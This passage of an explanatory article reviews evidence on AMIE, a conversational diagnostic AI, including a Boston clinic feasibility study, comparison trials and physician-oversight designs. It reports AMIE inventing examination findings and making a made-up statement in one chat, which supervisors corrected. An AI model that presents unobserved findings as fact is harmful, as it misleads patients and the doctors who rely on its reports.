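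Each patient in the May study saw either an AI or a physician, so the study didn't test the three-way arrangement and can't show whether a supervising doctor would catch the AI's mistakes. To expose invented findings, Shah and colleagues recommend that future systems label each examination finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred, and that evaluators have a record linking each conclusion to its evidence. A doctor who read that a patient's belly was tender could then check whether anyone had pressed on it.

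## What studies with real patients have found

AMIE's developers have published results with real patients only for text chat, and nobody else appears to have tested AMIE (Video) with real patients.

The best evidence therefore comes from an older text version, which the team tried at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment while a physician watched. The preprint came out in March 2026, and in October Schaekermann announced the peer-reviewed version in *The Lancet*.

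### A chat before the appointment

Urgent care here means a prompt appointment for a new problem that isn't an emergency. AMIE asked each patient about the problem, summarized what it had understood so the patient could correct it, then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The clinic's doctor was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the visit. AMIE also drafted a management plan, but neither the patient nor the doctor saw it. The researchers kept it for a later comparison.

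This version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no extra medical training. After 50 chats, the team switched to the faster but less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. The published results therefore come from both models.

Patients had to be adults already registered with the clinic. They also had to speak English as their main language, have a single complaint and use a computer rather than a phone. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint, and clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere. Recruitment was slow, and the researchers raised the payment for the chat from $25 to $50.

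| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled at the clinic during the study | 1,452 |
| Patients who agreed by phone to take part | 140 |
| Patients who signed the consent form and began a session | 114 |
| Patients who completed the chat | 100 |
| Patients who also attended the appointment | 98 |

Some accounts of the study give 100 patients and others 98 because the safety results cover all 100 chats, while the comparisons with doctors cover only the 98 patients whose appointments with a doctor went ahead. Of the other two, one had recovered and the other was outside Massachusetts, so the law didn't allow her video visit. Both later saw their doctors and came to no harm.

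Fourteen patients began a session but didn't finish the chat. Seven had technical problems or departed from the study's rules, and system failures stopped another five. The last two turned out to be ineligible because one wanted to discuss a pregnancy and the other mental health, rather than the complaint on their appointment record.

### The physicians who watched

Seven internists took turns supervising the chats. The patient shared their screen over a video call, and the supervisor followed the chat with camera and microphone off. The supervisor had instructions to stop the chat if they feared that the patient might harm themselves or someone else, if the chat caused serious distress, if they saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes.

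No supervisor stopped a chat, but in the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues report three occasions when a supervisor added something. In one, the supervisor asked more questions and ruled out an emergency. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, AMIE had described an operation as upcoming when the patient had already had it.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the *Lancet* version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to "as many as six" chats and mentions one made-up statement. The two versions may count small clarifications differently. Either number is consistent with supervisors having stopped no chats, because a supervisor who spotted an error could let the chat continue and correct the error a few minutes later.

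None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, which is encouraging, but 100 chats are too few to show that dangerous failures are rare. If one chat in 50 needed stopping, a run of 100 without a stop would still happen about 13% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean 300 stopped chats a year at a clinic that holds 10,000.

The study also had no patients who needed to go to an emergency department, the cases in which a mistake would matter most, so it doesn't show whether AMIE would have recognized them. Brodeur and colleagues add that patients knew a doctor was watching, which probably made them less likely to argue with AMIE or bring up doubtful claims from the internet.

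### Diagnoses without an answer sheet

Real patients have no scripted diagnosis, so three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output read each patient's records eight weeks after the visit and decided on the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two physicians then checked whether AMIE had listed that diagnosis or one very close to it.

AMIE's first suggested diagnosis was right for 55 of the 98 patients (56%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 66%). The right diagnosis was among its first three suggestions for 73 patients and among its first seven for 88.

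AMIE (Text) put the correct condition first in 90% of the acted cases in the August study, 34 points more than in the clinic. The clinic used an older version, which may explain part of the difference. But I doubt it explains most of it, because even a perfect diagnostician would struggle to score 90% from a chat with real patients. Some complaints can't be diagnosed without a blood test or a scan, and others go away before anyone finds the cause.

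For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. Many of the doctors had read AMIE's suggestions before they saw the patient, which makes the scoring less reliable for these cases. If AMIE suggested a sinus infection and the doctor agreed, the doctor would record that diagnosis and AMIE's answer would count as correct, even if both were wrong. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in the patients without a confirming test, though the difference wasn't significant and those cases may have been easier. Its accuracy remained high in the 46 patients whose diagnosis was based on a test, which is the more convincing result.

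### Plans that cost too much

Eight internists compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the clinicians who had seen the patients. Three of them rated each case, and the researchers used the middle rating. The ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or for the appropriateness (p = 0.1) and safety (p = 1.0) of the plans. The internists rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical (p = 0.003) and cost-effective (p = 0.004).

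The clinicians could examine the patient, look up old test results and read AMIE's chat with the patient, while AMIE had only what the patient typed. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) write in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that they expected the gaps in cost and practicality for this reason. For example, a doctor who can't examine a patient's sore abdomen has more reason to order a scan.

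The August study offers little evidence that adding video would solve this problem. AMIE (Video) did no better than AMIE (Text) on any of the measures of treatment. Access to the patient's records might help more. For example, a patient who had a normal heart scan last month doesn't need another, but AMIE can't see that result by text or video.

The comparison was better blinded than the one in August. The researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and had a language model put all the plans into one format. Even so, the evaluators offered a guess about who had written what in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. About 70% of their guesses were therefore correct, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some trace of AMIE's style or habits evidently survived the reformatting, though it is much harder to detect than a synthetic voice.

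Of the 100 patients, 62 had appointments with attending physicians (who have finished their training), 26 with supervised residents and 12 with nurse practitioners. An attending physician contributed to the residents' final plans, so the comparison fairly reflects the clinic's ordinary care, but it differs slightly from the one with board-certified physicians.

### What patients and doctors made of it

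Patients answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI before the chat, after it and after seeing the doctor. Their attitudes became significantly more positive after the chat and stayed that way. In interviews with 20 of them, many said they had started out sceptical. They liked having time to organize their thoughts, and they found AMIE easier to understand and less intimidating than a clinic. They also worried about what would happen to their data.

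Trust was weaker, with fewer than half of the patients feeling that AMIE was honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Most of the others were undecided or couldn't say, and fewer than 10% gave an unfavorable answer. In the August study, the actors rated AMIE (Video) as honest and trustworthy in 87% of consultations. The systems and questionnaires were not identical, but Brodeur and colleagues also found that real patients trusted AMIE less than actors had in their earlier text studies.

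The physicians who evaluated AMIE's conversations again rated them higher than the patients did. Their ratings were higher on all four questions that both groups answered, including the one about empathy. The physicians had few complaints, mostly that AMIE hadn't asked enough about past illnesses or family medical history.

The doctors' views are harder to interpret because they returned only 60 surveys for the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they said they hadn't had time to read AMIE's material. In the remaining 44, they found the material helpful for preparing for the visit in 33 and somewhat unhelpful in four, and considered it somewhat harmful in one. In 25 of the 44 (57%), they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did.

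In interviews, ten of the doctors compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said they could spend more of the visit checking and discussing the patient's story instead of collecting it. Some found the process inefficient because the transcript arrived at a different time from the rest of their preparation, so they had to review the same patient twice. A better connection to the clinic's records could fix that. The supervisors also warned that a doctor who reads AMIE's list first may settle on its top suggestion and stop considering other possibilities.

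### What a comparison group would add

The Boston study had a single arm, with every patient chatting with AMIE and no comparison group. It shows that patients at this clinic could use the system and that their doctors mostly found the result useful, but not that visits went better than they would have without AMIE. Patients who volunteer for such a study may be unusually well prepared anyway, and anyone who spends half an hour thinking about their symptoms before an appointment may tell a clearer story, even without AMIE. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam accept that the study doesn't support claims about how much AMIE improves on the usual way of working.

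A trial in China compared patients who used a similar system, PreA, with patients who didn't. PreA is a chatbot that takes a patient's history and writes a report for the doctor. According to the review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, researchers at two centers randomly assigned 2,138 participants to see a specialist with or without using PreA first. Among the 2,069 they analyzed, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't used it. Patients rated ease of communication 3.99 out of 5 with PreA and 3.44 without.

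PreA saved each doctor about 76 seconds per patient, and each patient spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot. A specialist who sees 40 patients a day would save around 50 minutes. It is unclear whether US doctors with much longer appointments would save any time. The control group was also a weak comparison, because its doctors received a report that contained only the patient's age and sex. A paper form might have achieved some of the same benefit.

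### The nationwide trial

Google's own randomized study is meant to provide this kind of evidence for its systems. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced the study, a collaboration with Included Health, in February 2026. They planned to recruit consenting patients from across the country and compare conversational AI, used as part of virtual care, with standard practice. The study still needed ethics board approval when it was announced.

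The study is meant to test whether the AI is helpful and safe for people with real complaints, compared with the care they would otherwise get. The announcement doesn't specify a main outcome or the number of patients, and it describes the two arms only in general terms. The AI might take a history before the doctor joins, as in Boston, or it might do much more. Schaekermann and Chen say that the study builds on AMIE and Google's other health research, but they don't mention AMIE (Video), which Google presented six months later. Google does not appear to have published any results.

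A trial could find high satisfaction without measuring missed diagnoses. Serious missed diagnoses are rare in urgent care, so a trial would need thousands of patients to show whether AI reduces them. Repeat visits and unnecessary prescriptions are more common and would be easier to study.

### Two systems already at work

Other companies' systems have reached far more patients than AMIE. Zeltzer and colleagues (2025, *Annals of Internal Medicine*) studied a virtual urgent care service at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. Patients first answer questions in a chat. If the AI's confidence is high enough, it suggests a diagnosis and treatment to the physician, who then sees the patient by video and makes the decisions.

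The researchers looked back at 461 visits from the summer of 2024 by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. The AI's suggestions agreed with the physician's final decisions in 57% of visits. Other physicians then reviewed the cases, including all the disagreements, and rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the treating physicians' in 67%. They judged the AI better in 21% of cases, the treating physicians better in 11%, and the two equal in the rest.

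These results don't show that the AI could have handled the visits alone. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and nobody knows how often the treating physicians had looked at them. The sample also left out visits in which the AI wasn't confident enough to make a suggestion. That filter is a sensible safety feature, but it might be hard to reproduce in AMIE. Brodeur and colleagues note that the Cedars-Sinai system combined several predictive models with fixed rules and handled a short list of common complaints. When they examined AMIE's internal reasoning, they found that its confidence rose during a chat whether or not it was right. A video system that called for a doctor only when its confidence was low would therefore miss many of its own mistakes.

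The study in Kenya, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), tested an AI that advises clinicians instead of talking to patients. It followed 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model, ran in the background as some clinicians wrote their notes and warned them of possible errors. The other clinicians worked without it. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

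Those are relative reductions, so a clinician who would have made 100 diagnostic errors made 84. Part of the success came from the clinics, which coached their staff to use the tool and followed up on whether they acted on its warnings. Although the reviewers found fewer errors, there was no significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough get better whatever the clinician does, so this result doesn't count heavily against the tool, but it's a reason not to treat physicians' ratings as a measure of health. The August study of AMIE (Video) has only ratings of that kind.

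A video system could borrow the Kenyan design, though nobody has reported trying this. AMIE's Perception agent could watch a doctor's video call and point out a limp or wince the doctor had missed, or suggest an examination. This would make use of AMIE's strongest results, since the doctors in the August study rarely examined anyone, and avoid the pauses and awkward turn-taking.

### How patients differ from actors

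Real patients describe their symptoms less reliably than actors, who have memorized theirs and agreed to answer questions about them. Reis and colleagues found in their *Nature Health* study that patients may leave more out when they believe they are talking to a chatbot. If a patient doesn't mention that a headache came on within seconds, a system that would have recognized a brain hemorrhage from the full story may suggest a migraine.

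The patients in Boston knew they were writing to an AI, but they also knew that a physician was watching and that their own doctor would get the transcript, so they may have taken more care than someone alone with a chatbot. Voice could reduce the problem because speaking takes less effort than typing, or it could make no difference if the problem comes from believing that a machine is listening.

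Another experiment suggests that ordinary people using a language model can do much worse than the model does on its own. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* by Bean, Payne and colleagues, who gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, which was no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Some participants gave the models too little information, and some didn't take up a correct suggestion. Tests with simulated patients had not predicted these results.

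The participants used general chatbots that mostly waited for questions. AMIE instead leads the conversation and asks for the information it needs, which should help a good deal. But UCSF CODEX argues that the real test for such systems is how they handle unstructured and incomplete information from people who need to know how urgent their problem is, and that clinicians are still better at this.

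Age adds to these difficulties. More than half of the Boston clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60, but about half of the study's participants were under 50. The supervisors said that older patients often took a long time to chat because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines and complicated medical histories. Speaking would remove the need to type, but the histories would be just as complicated. A patient with diabetes, heart failure and arthritis who complains of tiredness may have three overlapping explanations, and treating one condition can make another worse. The study admitted only patients with a single complaint, and most of the acted cases in August were built around one diagnosis.

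Two of the Boston patients wanted to talk about something other than what they had booked the appointment for. Doctors know that a patient may spend ten minutes on a sore throat and mention the lump in her breast only as she gets up to leave. Scripted patients raise a second concern like this only if it is in the script.

About one session in ten failed for technical or procedural reasons, even though the researchers had already excluded people without a suitable computer. Many patients needed help with passwords and screen sharing. Some of these problems came from the supervision arrangements, which a finished product might not need. But unlike text chat, AMIE (Video) needs a steady connection, a decent microphone and enough light, and patients have to point the camera at a knee or a belly. If the call freezes for three seconds while a patient holds out both arms, AMIE may miss the moment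 when one drops.

### Keeping a doctor in charge

Having one physician watch every chat is about the safest form of oversight, but it saves physicians no time. Brodeur and colleagues describe less time-consuming arrangements that others have tried. Physicians must rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot run by the French health insurer Alan, within 15 minutes. The researchers behind Therabot, a mental health chatbot, monitored its replies and contacted patients if one was inappropriate.

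In simulation, Google has also tested a variant of AMIE that takes a history but gives no individual medical advice (Vedadi and colleagues, 2025; also described by Stutz and Harris). After the chat, it sends a primary care physician a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. The physician can edit everything and decides what the patient hears. Because this review can wait until a convenient time, one doctor can oversee many chats.

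The study used 60 scenarios with patient actors. It compared AMIE with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians, who were also barred from giving advice while taking histories and passed their cases on in the same way. AMIE took histories and summarized cases better than both groups, and its cases led to better final decisions after a physician's review. Reviewing a case also took physicians less time than a full consultation had taken in earlier work. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the results probably understate the clinicians' ability, because clinicians aren't used to withholding advice from patients.

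Physician supervision works for text consultations because the physician can read everything AMIE had to go on. If a summary states that the pain began on Tuesday, the physician can check that against the transcript. Video is harder to check because a transcript wouldn't show that a patient had moved the wrong knee, so the supervisor would have to find that moment in the recording. Linking each finding to a few seconds of video would make this quick. A trial with real patients could then measure how often supervisors watch the clips and what they catch.
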